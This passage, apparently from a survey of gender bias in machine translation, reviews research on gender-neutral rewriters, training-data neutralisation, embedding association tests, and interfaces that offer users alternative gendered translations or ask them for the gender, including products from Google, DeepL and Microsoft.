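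To produce the biased versions, they translated the sentences into English and back with ordinary translation software. For example, "mit einem\*r Schüler\*in" ("with a pupil") uses the gender star to include all genders. The English "a student" doesn't mark gender, and the software defaults to the masculine when translating it back, which gives "mit einem Schüler", a male pupil. In a sample of 100 sentences, about 90% of the gender-fair forms came back as masculine. This bias, which the rewriter is supposed to remove, thus produced the training data without any handwritten rules for German grammar.

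Translating the sentences back also changed other words, and the network would have learned to imitate those changes. Amrhein and colleagues therefore took only the masculine words from the new sentence and inserted them into the original. This sometimes produced ungrammatical inputs, but the targets were still sentences that people had written. The researchers trained the network on 8.8 million sentence pairs from the web. They also used a German language model to generate extra sentences about individuals, which were rare in the web data, and a modified translator to produce more feminine inputs.

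The neural rewriter was useful but far from reliable. On 1,200 gendered sentences from German newspapers, it cut the word error rate from 20.56% to 13.18%, compared with 15.01% for a rule-based German system. The rules were much better than the network at rewriting masculine forms (7.81% against 13.33%) but didn't cover feminine ones, so the network's overall lead depends on the test having equal numbers of masculine and feminine forms. The network's error rate was much lower for plurals (4.67%) than for singulars (19.69%).

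Readers still considered the flawed output an improvement. Amrhein and colleagues asked 294 volunteers, 82 of them non-binary, to rate paragraphs for gender-fairness on a scale from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 1.79, the rewriter's versions 2.93 and versions by a human 3.98. About 68% of participants disagreed that an error-free text with, for example, generic masculines is preferable to a gender-fair one with mistakes. The volunteers were recruited through the mailing lists and social media channels of groups opposed to gender discrimination, so they represent likely users, and German readers in general may disagree.

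This rewriter produces forms with a gender star, which refer to all genders, so its output is not strictly neutral. A neutral form such as "Lehrende" ("those who teach") does not refer to gender at all. The same method could in principle work for neutral German, but suitable training sentences would be harder to collect, because neutral wording often looks like any other text and can't be found with a simple search, as gender stars can.

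The German rewriter also works without the source text. It is meant to neutralise words for specific, known people as well, because a "he" in a machine translation may be a guess. This protects people whom the translation system has misgendered, but it also removes genders that the source stated.

### Newer results for Italian and French

Large language models can now rewrite text in these languages without special training. In *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models on the 750 gendered Italian sentences in mGeNTE whose English sources give no gender. The task often requires rebuilding the sentence, as when "Spero di essere stato chiaro" ("I hope I have been clear", said by a man) becomes "Spero di avere espresso con chiarezza" ("I hope I have expressed clearly").

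GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, performed best, with up to 89.07% of its sentences fully neutral. It also kept close to the original meaning, scoring up to 93.21 out of 100 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original sentence, compared with an average of 93.34 for the professionals' neutral versions. The open models, which anyone can download and run, performed much less well. They usually failed by leaving gendered words in place, and several hardly changed the sentences at all.

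Piergentili and colleagues gave six smaller models extra training on 162,778 artificial pairs of gendered and neutral sentences. The models' output became more neutral, but they also began to invent unrelated content, possibly because many of the pairs did not match in meaning. When the researchers used only the better-matched half of the pairs, the models stayed faithful to the original but neutralised less, and two were worse at neutralising than before the extra training.

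The 89% can't be compared directly with GPT-4's scores on GATE X-E. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the Italian sentences were neutral, and it could accept any suitable wording. Every sentence in the test also needed neutralising, so a model that removed gender indiscriminately would have lost no points. The result therefore doesn't measure over-neutralisation.

A small model trained for the task can sometimes beat a much larger one that is only prompted. In *Fine-Tuning vs Prompting Techniques for Gender-Fair Rewriting of Machine Translations*, Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño (2025) worked with the schwa (ə), a new Italian ending that some non-binary people use. They trained a model with only 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on about 2,000 pairs of sentences. It gave the correct form for 67% of the words that should have changed. The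 best prompted model, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral, reached 31% with 32 examples in its prompt. Training may work better for the schwa because the ending is rare in the text that general models learn from. Typical mistakes included changing only part of a phrase, as in "lə miə amicə tedesca" ("my German friend"), where the last word is still feminine.

*GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) makes French text gender-neutral only by using collective nouns, which limits the system to sentences about groups.

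### Steering a model by masking neurons

The latest approach intervenes inside the language model while it rewrites. A neuron in such a model is a unit that produces a number for each piece of text the model processes. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) looked for neurons that respond mainly to masculine, feminine or neutral English, then switched off the masculine and feminine ones to make the output more neutral.

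To find these neurons, they fed a model thousands of sentences of each kind and recorded the activations. They scored every neuron on three measures. The first was the difference between its average activation for one category, such as neutral sentences, and for all others, divided by the typical spread of its activations. The second compared how often the neuron was active for each group, and the third measured how large the difference in activation was relative to the neuron's usual level. They selected only neurons that clearly favoured one category. In the larger of their two datasets, most of the selected neurons were in the model's first three layers, which suggests that the model picks up pronouns and gendered job titles early.

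They tested the method on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, two open models from 2024 with about 8 and 7 billion parameters. The prompt already asked for a neutral rewrite, so the tests checked whether masking improved on the prompt alone. In the best of four tests, the method raised the share of neutral words by 0.22 percentage points, or about one extra neutral word in every 450. In the other three, the share stayed the same or fell slightly. An older masking method raised it by 5.81 points in one test but lowered it in the rest.

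Human judgements were more favourable. Two annotators compared samples of 200 rewrites with and without masking. With masking, the share with the intended gender rose from 85.4% to 99.0% according to one and from 86.9% to 94.4% according to the other. They disagreed about the effect on meaning. One found that masking preserved it slightly better, while the other judged that the share of rewrites with the meaning intact fell from 93.4% to 85.9%. The samples mixed masculine, feminine and neutral targets, so the neutral ones may account for little of the improvement.

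For now, masking adds little to a good prompt, and it requires access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI do not give to outsiders. You et al. also tested rewriting only in English, where a neutral sentence usually needs just a different pronoun or noun. In Italian, suppressing "stato" and "stata" would not be enough, because the model would still have to find another way to build the sentence.

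## The case for neutralising the training data

A rewriter corrects a translation only after the model has written it. The model still links doctors with men and will produce "he" again in the next sentence. Neutralising the training data is an attempt to remove the cause. A model trained on text that often calls a doctor "they" may not link the job with men.

If neutralising the training data worked, developers wouldn't need to run a second program on every translation. It could also prevent errors that a neutral rewriter can't fix, such as "el doctor" for a doctor whom the source calls "her". A model with a weaker association between doctors and men might use the pronoun and produce "la doctora".

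Neutralising the training data works only if neutral text weakens a model's gender associations and weaker associations produce fairer translations. Researchers have mostly tested these two steps separately, and often in experiments that involved no translation.

### Gender-swapped copies and singular "they"

An older remedy for skewed data is counterfactual data augmentation. For each sentence with gendered words, a program adds a copy with the genders swapped. For example, it copies "The doctor finished his shift" as "The doctor finished her shift", so male and female doctors appear equally often in the training data. In *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*, Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023) swap pronouns, paired nouns such as "actor" and "actress", and first names.

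Swapping genders balances men and women, but each doctor is still either male or female, so a model trained on the copies still has to choose a gender. Lund and colleagues therefore extended the method to singular "they". They suspected that changing every "he" to "they" wasn't enough, because English text is already full of plural "they" and the new examples might look plural too. Their program identifies what a pronoun refers to and changes the pronoun only if it finds a singular noun, as in "The doctor finished their shift". It also uses "themself", which is harder to read as a plural than "themselves".

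Augmentation adds new sentences and keeps the old ones, whereas pronoun neutralisation replaces the old ones. This affects how much of the data has to change.

### How much neutral text is enough

Suppose a model is trained on many English translations of one Turkish sentence about a doctor, and 80% of them use "he" and 20% use "she". If the model's probabilities match these shares exactly and it always picks the most likely word, it will write "he" every time.

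Now a developer rewrites a share f of both kinds to "they". The new shares are:

- "he": 0.8 × (1 − f)
- "she": 0.2 × (1 − f)
- "they": f

"They" becomes the most probable pronoun only when f is greater than 0.8 × (1 − f), which means f must exceed 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. If the developer rewrites 40% of the translations, 48% still have "he", 12% have "she" and 40% have "they", so the model still writes "he" every time, even though its probabilities have changed a great deal. If the developer rewrites 50%, the model writes "they" every time.

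More generally, if the more common pronoun has a share p, the threshold is p/(1 + p). This is never more than half, and it falls to a third when "he" and "she" are equally common, so swapping genders first to balance them would make neutralisation easier. Adding "they" copies without deleting anything takes more work, because all the "he" sentences stay and the developer would need copies of more than 80% of the translations.

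Real models generalise between sentences, so "they" in a sentence about a nurse can affect the translation of a sentence about a doctor, and beam search compares whole sentences. The 44% is therefore no guide to practice. But the threshold is a good reason to check a system's actual translations, because its probabilities can improve without changing them.

### When the source does state a gender

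The Turkish sentence "Annem evde, çünkü hasta" means "My mother is at home because she is ill". The word "annem" ("my mother") makes the gender clear. A program that neutralises pronouns using only the English text would produce "My mother is at home because they are ill", which sounds as if several people are ill. A model trained on many such sentence pairs would over-neutralise in the same way.

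The damage could be worse with a source like German "Sie ist Ärztin" ("she is a doctor"), where both the pronoun and the noun are feminine. Pairing it with "They are a doctor" would train the model to ignore the words it should rely on.

No value of f avoids this, because f applies to all sentences alike. The developer needs to rewrite only the translations whose source gives no gender, which means checking the source of every training pair. GPT-4 had mixed success at this task as a rewriter. A systematic mistake in the training data can also recur in any translation the model produces, whereas a rewriter's mistake affects only one.

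Gender swapping has a similar difficulty, because both halves of a pair have to change together. Lund and colleagues faced this problem when swapping gender in pairs of faulty and corrected English sentences, and they discarded pairs in which the swaps didn't match. They note that translation data pose a similar challenge.

A target language like Italian has no equivalent of singular "they", so developers would need large numbers of properly neutral translations. Savoldi and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 on gender-neutral translation into Italian, name the lack of such data as the main obstacle for conventional translation models.

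### Word associations before and after

*From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI* (Bartl and Leavy, 2024) is the most direct test of whether neutral text weakens associations, though it involves no translation and so applies to translation only by analogy. Bartl and Leavy took about 250 million words of English from websites, news and Wikipedia and made a second copy, replacing "he" and "she" with "they" and 91 gendered nouns with neutral versions. They used the rule-based version of the NeuTral Rewriter because the neural version often turned rare words into gibberish on this messier text.

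They trained Word2Vec on each copy. This older program learns a list of numbers, called a vector or word embedding, for every word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. If "engineer" often appears in the same contexts as "man" and "father", its vector ends up close to theirs.

The Word Embedding Association Test measures such links. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For a word w, the test calculates

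s(w) = average similarity of w to male words − average similarity of w to female words.

It then adds up s(w) for one list of words, such as typically male jobs, and subtracts the total for another list, such as typically female jobs. A result of zero means the two lists have the same overall association with men relative to women. Researchers usually report an effect size, which divides the difference between the lists by how widely the individual words' scores vary.

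| Association | Raw score, original text | Raw score, neutral text | Effect size, original text | Effect size, neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names with career and family | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| Maths and arts with men and women | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.37 | 1.51 |
| Science and arts with men and women | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| Typically male and female jobs with men and women | 0.97 | 0.76 | 1.49 | 1.48 |
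| Computing and childcare with men and women | 0.81 | 0.69 | 1.87 | 1.18 |
| Flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.51 | 1.44 |

Bartl and Leavy conclude that neutral text reduces stereotyping, since the raw score fell in all five gender tests. The drop was largest for jobs, at about 22%. But the score for flowers and insects, which has nothing to do with gender, also fell, by 7%, more than the score for science and arts. Some of the decline may therefore reflect a general change in the vectors. The effect sizes support the conclusion even less, since only the one for computing and childcare fell substantially and two of the five rose.

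Another test measured how accurately a simple classifier could tell the 500 most male-associated words from the 500 most female-associated ones. The classifier was right 98% of the time with the original vectors and 96% with those from neutral text, so nearly all the information about gender remained.

For comparison, Bartl and Leavy deleted the component that most clearly represents gender from the original vectors, a method called hard debiasing. This cut four of the five raw scores to about zero, but the classifier then got every word right. Vectors can evidently have a low association score and still contain a lot of gender information.

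### Fine-tuning language models on neutral text

Bartl and Leavy (2024) had earlier tried an approach with language models that needs less computation. In *From Showgirls to Performers*, they fine-tuned GPT-2, RoBERTa and PHI-1.5, which means they gave the finished models further training on a small dataset, in this case roughly half a million words. In one version of the text they replaced only gendered nouns, for example "huntsman" with "hunter", using a new catalogue of 692 pairs. In the other they also changed "he" and "she" to "they". They fine-tuned each model on each version twice, once with one pass through the data and once with three, which produced twelve fine-tuned models.

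One measure was CrowS-Pairs, which uses 262 pairs of sentences about gender to test how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence. All twelve models moved closer to the ideal score of 50%. RoBERTa improved most, from 60.15% to 49.04% in the best case, while GPT-2 only went from 56.87% to between 54% and 55%. Neutralising the pronouns as well as the nouns made almost no difference for GPT-2 and PHI-1.5 and had an inconsistent effect on RoBERTa.

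A second measure, RedditBias, compares sentences from Reddit, such as one about someone's mother being devoted to cleaning, with versions about the other gender. The gender score improved in two of the twelve models and got worse in ten, which contradicts the first measure. On a third test, GPT-2 completed sentences with hurtful words less often after fine-tuning, but PHI-1.5 did so more often when the sentences were about men or women.

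Bartl and Leavy describe an overall reduction in stereotyping but acknowledge that the measures disagree. The experiment has no comparison with models fine-tuned on the same text in its original wording, so some of the changes, good or bad, may come from the additional training.

In a follow-up, *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) gave models a sentence about a sportsman, a sportswoman or an athlete and measured how likely each model was to continue with "he", "she" or "they". Without special training, even Qwen2.5, the largest model they tested, was only 12% as likely to use "they" as "he" after a neutral noun. The GPT-2 trained on neutral pronouns strongly preferred "they", but as a side effect it did so after "sportswoman" too. Such over-neutralisation is expected when every pronoun in the training text is replaced regardless of context, and Bartl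 and colleagues advise replacing fewer pronouns.

The fine-tuned GPT-2 still gave "men" a higher probability than "women" or "people" as a continuation after a neutral plural noun such as "athletes". It had learned to use a different pronoun, but it apparently still associated groups of athletes with men. A model that readily writes "they" is a real improvement for non-binary people, but this result is discouraging for the claim that neutral text removes stereotypes.

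### Do weaker associations mean fairer output?

Much of the research on word vectors assumes that lower association scores lead to fairer software. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made vectors more or less biased, partly by removing stereotypical or counter-stereotypical sentences from the training text. They then used the vectors in programs that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured whether the programs treated groups differently.

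Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the association score and the program's bias across hundreds of models in English and Spanish. The two rose and fell together in a handful of conditions, but in most they had no correlation or a negative one. The researchers recommend measuring bias in the application itself.

One objection is that the two kinds of test may have measured different things. A score for "career" and "family" might not predict how a program handles "farmer" and "nurse". *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) therefore proposes taking the words for the association test from the sentences used to test the application.

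The closest evidence from translation is *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024), although it changed a model's vectors rather than its training data. The study removed gender information from the vectors for occupations in an English translation model, then tested the model on the 1,584 WinoMT sentences that go against a stereotype. With the best settings, the share of people translated with the right gender rose from 57.7% to 61.9% in German, from 45.6% to 48.4% in Hebrew, and only from 41.0% to 41.2% in Russian.

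These gains were modest, and they depended on which part of the model the researchers modified. Two of the three methods lowered accuracy when applied to the part that processes the English sentence. Since every test sentence stated a gender, the experiment can't show whether weaker associations would lead a model to leave gender open when the source doesn't state it. To do that, the model must also assign enough probability to a neutral form to produce it.

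### Teaching a grammar corrector to accept "they"

Lund and colleagues at Grammarly wanted to make a grammar corrector more likely to accept such a form. Like a translation model, a grammar corrector learns from pairs of texts, but both texts in each pair are in English, so this too is evidence by analogy.

Grammar correctors have often treated singular "they" as an error. A corrector might change "I asked Alex their phone number" to "his phone number", or "They are a linguist" to "They are linguists". The first correction may misgender Alex, and the second implies that "they" can't refer to one person.

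To measure the problem, the researchers took 195 test sentences with "he" or "she" and rewrote each with singular "they". They scored the corrections on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises unnecessary changes heavily. GECToR, a corrector from 2020, scored 9.54 points lower on the "they" versions. After fine-tuning on 2.2 million ordinary sentence pairs, the gap was 5.86 points. Adding 50,000 pairs with singular "they" reduced it to 1.40 points, with no significant loss on the original sentences.

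A linguist also counted the corrections that replaced singular "they" with a gendered pronoun or treated it as plural. There were 32 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8 when the "they" pairs were added to the training data. Adding only gender-swapped pairs, which balance "he" and "she", resulted in 34, and adding both kinds resulted in 7.

The "they" pairs made up only about 2% of the data, far below the 44% in the invented example. But the corrector's task was easier, because "they" was already in the sentence and it only had to learn to leave it there. A model translating Turkish "o" has to produce "they" instead of the more common "he", so it may well need many more examples.

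### Two experiments with translation models

Two experiments changed the examples a translation model learned from, and neither used singular "they" as the neutral translation.

Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, worked on translation from English into German and Spanish. These languages have no generally accepted neutral ending for a word like "trainer", so the researchers invented placeholders for the article and the ending, which could later be replaced with a real form such as the Spanish ending "-e". They fine-tuned existing models on a small set of artificial sentences like "the trainer finished their work". In some versions, a tag after the noun marked the gender to use.

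The test used 1,826 WinoMT sentences with "they" as the pronoun. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the right person a neutral form in 2.7% of the German sentences and 4.2% of the Spanish ones. Without tags, fine-tuning raised this to only 13.5% and 6.4%. With tags, the best results were 27.3% and 56.5%. Even these are poor, considering that the tag supplied the answer and the software only had to choose between versions of its usual translation that differed in gender. For sentences about men and women, the same approach reached 84.1% in German and 83.1% in Spanish.

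Saunders and colleagues attribute the low scores to unfamiliar words, since most of the neutral job titles were absent from the models' training data, including the fine-tuning data. Savoldi and colleagues judge that the method didn't generalise from its small artificial dataset. In 2024 they knew of no other attempt to build a gender-neutral translation model.

The neutral form also spread to people it was not meant for. In the most accurate German version, the share of sentences in which the other person also received it rose by 28.2 percentage points. Training examples that paired people of different genders reduced this increase to 4.4 points, but accuracy for the intended person fell to 19.4%. In Spanish, similar examples produced both the highest accuracy and almost no spread.

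Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, had much better results in the other direction, from genderless languages into English. Each of their sentences mentions a man and a woman and then uses a pronoun that could refer to either. In some, the context settles which one. For example, if Carl is a programmer and Susan is a musician, the person who writes code is presumably Carl. The context doesn't help when a Turkish sentence describes Sally and Adam as rivals and then uses the genderless pronoun "o" for the one who runs faster. The correct translation is then "One runs faster". Zahraei and Emami rejected "they" because readers could take it to mean both people.

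They fine-tuned mBART-50, an openly available translation model, on 1,810 such examples, expanded to 5,430 by varying the order and punctuation. In cases where a stereotype might have influenced the choice of pronoun, the original model wrote "he" 51.3% of the time, "she" 35.1% and "one" 0.7%. The fine-tuned model wrote "one" in 93.4% of these cases. It did nearly as well when translating from Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were not in the training data. GPT-4 wrote "one" in only 2.5% of these cases, but nobody had told it that "one" was the expected answer.

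When the context made the gender clear, the model used "one" in only 3.9% of cases, and its accuracy rose from about 42% to 79%, averaged over the six languages. The training set included sentences with and without such context, and used "he" or "she" where the context called for it. This supports neutralising selectively rather than by blanket replacement, which led GPT-2 to call a sportswoman "they".

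However, the training and test sentences follow much the same pattern, and "one" works only because the sentence introduces two people first, so "One is a doctor" is not a usable translation of "o bir doktor". The specialised training also made the model slightly worse at ordinary translation. On a general test, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human translation fell from 0.41 to 0.38, and a separate quality score dropped for all six languages.

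## The case for offering several versions or asking the user

Someone translating "I was born in Rome" into Italian usually knows who "I" is. A woman would write "sono nata a Roma" and a man "sono nato a Roma". Software could avoid the choice with "la mia città natale è Roma" ("my native city is Rome"), which is accurate. But a woman writing about herself may not want to leave her gender out, and she could have answered in a second if the software had asked instead of rewording her sentence.

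On this view, the user should supply the missing gender. The system should show the possible translations or ask which one the user wants, rather than choose a neutral form. Danielle Saunders, a research scientist at the translation company DeepL, says of ambiguity more generally that developers side-stepped it because they had no way of knowing what the user wanted.

Each version can also be ordinary Italian, without the heavy phrases that neutral wording sometimes needs. Readers who see two versions learn that the source did not specify the gender. They cannot tell this from a single fluent translation, whether it is a guess or a neutral rewording.

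### Google's paired translations

In December 2018 Google Translate began to show a feminine and a masculine translation for some single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for phrases and sentences from Turkish into English. For single words, Google only had to add genders to its dictionary. Sentences were harder, and Johnson describes a method with three steps:

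1. A classifier decides whether the Turkish sentence leaves the gender open. A list of pronouns isn't enough for this, because Turkish often omits them. "Biliyor mu?" has no pronoun and can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Google trained the classifier on thousands of sentences that people had labelled, and estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous.
2. The translation model produces a feminine, a masculine and an ordinary translation. A tag at the start of the Turkish sentence specifies the gender, and the model followed the tag 99% of the time.
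3. A filter checks that the feminine and masculine versions differ only in gender. If one has "really" where the other has "actually", the user sees only the ordinary translation.

The last step discarded many usable pairs. Users saw both versions for only about 60% of qualifying queries, and for the rest they got a single guess, as before.

*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes the replacement, which makes one translation, checks whether it has added a gender, and if so uses a rewriter to produce the version with the opposite gender. It then checks that nothing else has changed. For translation into English, Google no longer needs a separate classifier for every source language. To train the rewriter, Google swapped the pronouns in a large collection of English sentences and used a language model to choose between possible replacements,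 as Sun and colleagues later did for singular "they".

Google measured "bias reduction", the relative drop in how often the system adds a gender the source doesn't support. A fall from 90% of cases to 45%, for example, is a 50% reduction. For Turkish, bias reduction rose from 60% with the 2018 method to 95%, and it was at least 90% for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. When the system showed a pair of translations, it was right to do so 97% of the time. These are good results by Google's measure, but the measure counts showing "he" and "she" together as not choosing a gender, so it can't detect cases where neither pronoun fits.

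### One choice for each person

Google's method gives everyone in a sentence the same gender. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Apple, uses the example "The secretary was angry with the boss". The method would offer two Spanish translations, one with two men and one with two women, and neither would suit a user who wants a male secretary and a female boss.

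Covering every combination of genders for two people takes four translations. In general, n people require 2ⁿ versions if each has two possible genders, or 3ⁿ if a neutral form is a third possibility. Three people therefore require 8 or 27 versions, and ten require 1,024 or 59,049, which is more than any user would read.

Garg and colleagues avoid it by storing one translation with slots:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

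Three slots with two forms each would allow 2³ = 8 sentences, but half are ungrammatical, such as "El secretario estaba enojada", where a masculine noun has a feminine adjective. The system therefore links each slot to the English word it depends on. The first two slots belong to "secretary" and the third to "boss", so choosing a female secretary fills in both "La secretaria" and "enojada". The user makes two choices, and the software doesn't have to write out every version.

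A translation model can learn to produce the slots and links itself. It writes both forms of a phrase, with special markers around and between them. The links come from attention, the mechanism that lets a model give more weight to some source words than others while it writes. Garg and colleagues trained one part of this mechanism, an attention head, to concentrate on the right English word for each slot. They did this by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

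L = L(translation) − (λ/k) × Σ log P(correct English word for slot i)

Here k is the number of slots, and λ sets how much the links matter compared with the translation. If the head gives the correct word a low probability, the logarithm is a large negative number and the loss goes up.

Ordinary translations don't have slots, so the researchers built a program to add them. It finds the people whose gender the English sentence doesn't specify, turns the existing translation into an all-masculine and an all-feminine version, merges the two into one sentence with slots, and links each slot to a person. Both versions can differ from the original only in their gendered forms, which prevents the "really" and "actually" problem.

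The finished model was good at detecting when to offer a choice. In Spanish, it offered alternatives for 92% of the sentences that needed them, and 94.3% of the sentences for which it offered alternatives needed them. Russian had the lowest scores of the six target languages, at 77.2% and 80.7%. The model linked between 91% and 94.6% of the slots to the right person.

The slots themselves matched the human annotations less often, at 62.4% of those the model produced in Spanish and only 37.6% in Russian. Different but acceptable wording probably explains much of the mismatch, because when the researchers' program added slots to an existing human translation, at least 87% of them matched in both languages. Ordinary translation quality hardly suffered. The model's score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, did not fall in German or Spanish and fell by at most 0.7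 points in the other languages.

The slots hold only masculine and feminine forms, although Garg and colleagues suggest that neutral terms could be added. That would work for a neutral noun that fits in the same place. But "chi percepisce una pensione" ("whoever receives a pension") takes a singular verb, while "i pensionati" takes a plural one, so the slot would have to include the verb. For "non ho mai messo piede lì" ("I have never set foot there"), it would have to include the whole sentence. If two people appear in one such slot, the software again has to list combinations.

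### Prompting a language model for both versions

A general-purpose language model can produce pairs without any of this machinery. In *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's Llama 2 a prompt with eight examples, each an English sentence followed by a masculine and a feminine translation. They compared Llama 2 with NLLB, a dedicated translation model that returns one version.

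NLLB, which produced a single version, scored 40.07 BLEU points against masculine human translations and 28.67 against feminine ones, so its output was much closer to the masculine translations. Llama's feminine versions scored over ten points higher than NLLB's output against the feminine translations, and its masculine versions scored slightly higher against the masculine ones.

When a sentence states a person's gender, the masculine and feminine versions should be the same, but the feminine version was less accurate in all six languages tested. In Spanish, it gave 34.2% of people the right gender, compared with 49.4% for the masculine version and 50% for an ordinary translation by the same model. Llama 2 apparently translated some men as women when asked for a feminine version. Sánchez and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model relies on context to determine gender, because the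 two versions differed little in quality on general text. This is weak evidence, since much general text contains few words whose gender could be wrong.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models are much better at preserving a stated gender, as the Chinese–Portuguese test showed. Even so, a prompt that asks for two versions should also tell the model when to return only one.

### Putting the question to the user

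When a text mentions several people, asking the user is easier to manage than listing every version, because ten people need at most ten questions. Michal Měchura's tool Fairslator asks such questions about translations produced by other software. If a German translation uses "der Arzt" for a doctor of unstated gender, the user can specify a woman, and Fairslator changes it to "die Ärztin" and adjusts the words that depend on it.

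Měchura redeveloped the tool in 2026. The earlier version used hand-written rules to make these changes. Fairslator's website calls this process "reinflection" and compares it with Google's rewriting. Google's rewriter learns from data, which probably takes a lot of examples, computing power and staff. Měchura reports comparable results from rules, but somebody has to write them for every target language.

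DeepL introduced a similar feature, Clarify, in March 2025. The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025) says it asks users about words with several meanings and references to gender, among other things. heise online's *DeepL* reports that the company launched it for paying customers, and DeepL's *Clarify* says it works between English and German. Users had often raised the issue of gender before the launch. A DeepL product designer gives the example of "doctor", which is the same word for everyone in English but not in German.

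### What the large companies offer in 2026

In 2018 both Kuczmarski and Johnson wrote that Google wanted to address non-binary gender later, but in mid-2026 Google's help page still described only feminine and masculine translations. They are available for single words in several languages, and for short phrases and sentences in fewer. The two versions appear in alphabetical order of their labels, so in English the feminine comes first. A user who saves one version saves both.

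In principle, Google's newer features give users more ways to ask about a translation. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (Sheets, 2026) announces alternative translations with explanations and a button for follow-up questions. The announcement is about idioms and tone and doesn't mention gender, though a user could presumably ask about it. Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Translate similarly lets users adjust tone, audience and style.

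Microsoft provides the clearest example of a neutral option. In a preview of its translation service for developers, it listed male, female and neutral gender settings. The general release that Microsoft (2026) announced in June also has gender controls. According to Microsoft's documentation, they work only when the customer chooses a large language model instead of the standard translation system. The controls are for programmers, so a person using an app sees them only if the app's developer has included them.

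Apple contributed the slot method. Garg and colleagues present it as a basis for new interfaces and an aid to human translators, but they don't announce a product.

### Taking the answer from the speaker's voice

Some developers try to infer the missing gender without asking the user, and when the source is speech, the voice is the obvious evidence. In September 2026, researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Indore presented HGAST, a tool that corrects translations from spoken English into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. In Hindi, "I went" ends in "gaya" if the speaker is a man and "gayi" if she is a woman, and existing systems often give women the masculine verb.

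Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026) describes what is in effect a gender rewriter that also uses the voice recording. The tool infers the speaker's gender from the voice, works out which verb form the sentence needs, has a language model substitute approved words, and checks that the meaning and grammar haven't changed.

Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) reports accuracy for female speakers of 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi. That would largely remove the masculine default for these women. But accuracy for women alone is weak evidence for the method, because a tool that used feminine verbs for everybody would also score 100%.

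The deeper objection is that a person's voice doesn't determine their gender. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) accepts this criticism, which earlier researchers had made with transgender people and children in mind. Its system has an automatic mode that infers gender from the voice and two manual modes, masculine and feminine, for users who would rather choose. The manual modes let a trans woman with a low voice avoid being misgendered, provided she knows about them and can reach the settings, but they don't help somebody who wants neither form.

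Removing the voice detector might not solve the problem. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues) found that traditional speech translation models capture information about the speaker's gender even without an added gender detector. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues) warns that such systems can misgender speakers by defaulting to the masculine or by assuming gender from the voice.

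Guessing a speaker's gender from pitch replaces a stereotype about jobs with one about voices. It's probably right more often, but the mistakes affect the people who already get misgendered most. It also helps only with words about the speaker, since a recording of somebody saying "my doctor called" contains no evidence of the doctor's gender. An app could instead ask the speaker's gender once and remember the answer.

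### When nobody can choose

The case for asking the user is much stronger when people translate their own words than when they translate somebody else's. A person who pastes a Turkish email into Google Translate may know nothing about the doctor it mentions, and so can't choose between a version with "he" and one with "she". Showing both is still more honest than guessing, but anyone who wants to forward the translation has to pick one or rewrite it.

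Asking the user for a gender makes no sense when the sentence isn't about one particular person. "A doctor must keep records" is about any doctor, and "the citizens" may be several million people. A feminine version narrows the meaning, and so does a masculine one unless readers take it as generic. Neutral wording is the better solution here, even when the user is willing to answer.

Much translation also happens without a user to ask. A shop may translate 100,000 product reviews overnight, and a website may translate each page as it loads. If a tenth of the reviews were ambiguous, the shop would have at least 10,000 questions to answer about the gender of strangers. Garg and colleagues faced a small version of this problem when they tested their model on a general collection that expects one translation per sentence. They had the software fill each slot with the form to which it assigned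 the higher probability, which brings back the guessing that the slots were meant to avoid.

Supporters of choice can reply that a company can set a policy in advance, as Microsoft's setting allows, so that one decision covers the whole batch. This works well only if one of the settings is neutral, since choosing "male" or "female" for every reviewer would make the error uniform. A website could also keep the slots in the page and let each reader switch between versions, but this would give readers control over the wording without giving them any information about the people described.

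Offering only a masculine and a feminine version also leaves out non-binary people. A form that asks them "man or woman?" can be worse than software that wrongly guesses "he", because the form requires them to give a false answer. Garg and colleagues and Sánchez and colleagues both acknowledge that their methods are binary. The usual response is to add a third version, as GATE X-E does with its feminine, masculine and neutral rewrites. The software then still has to be able to write neutral wording, and somebody has to decide which version appears when the user doesn't respond.

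## The case for forms that name non-binary people

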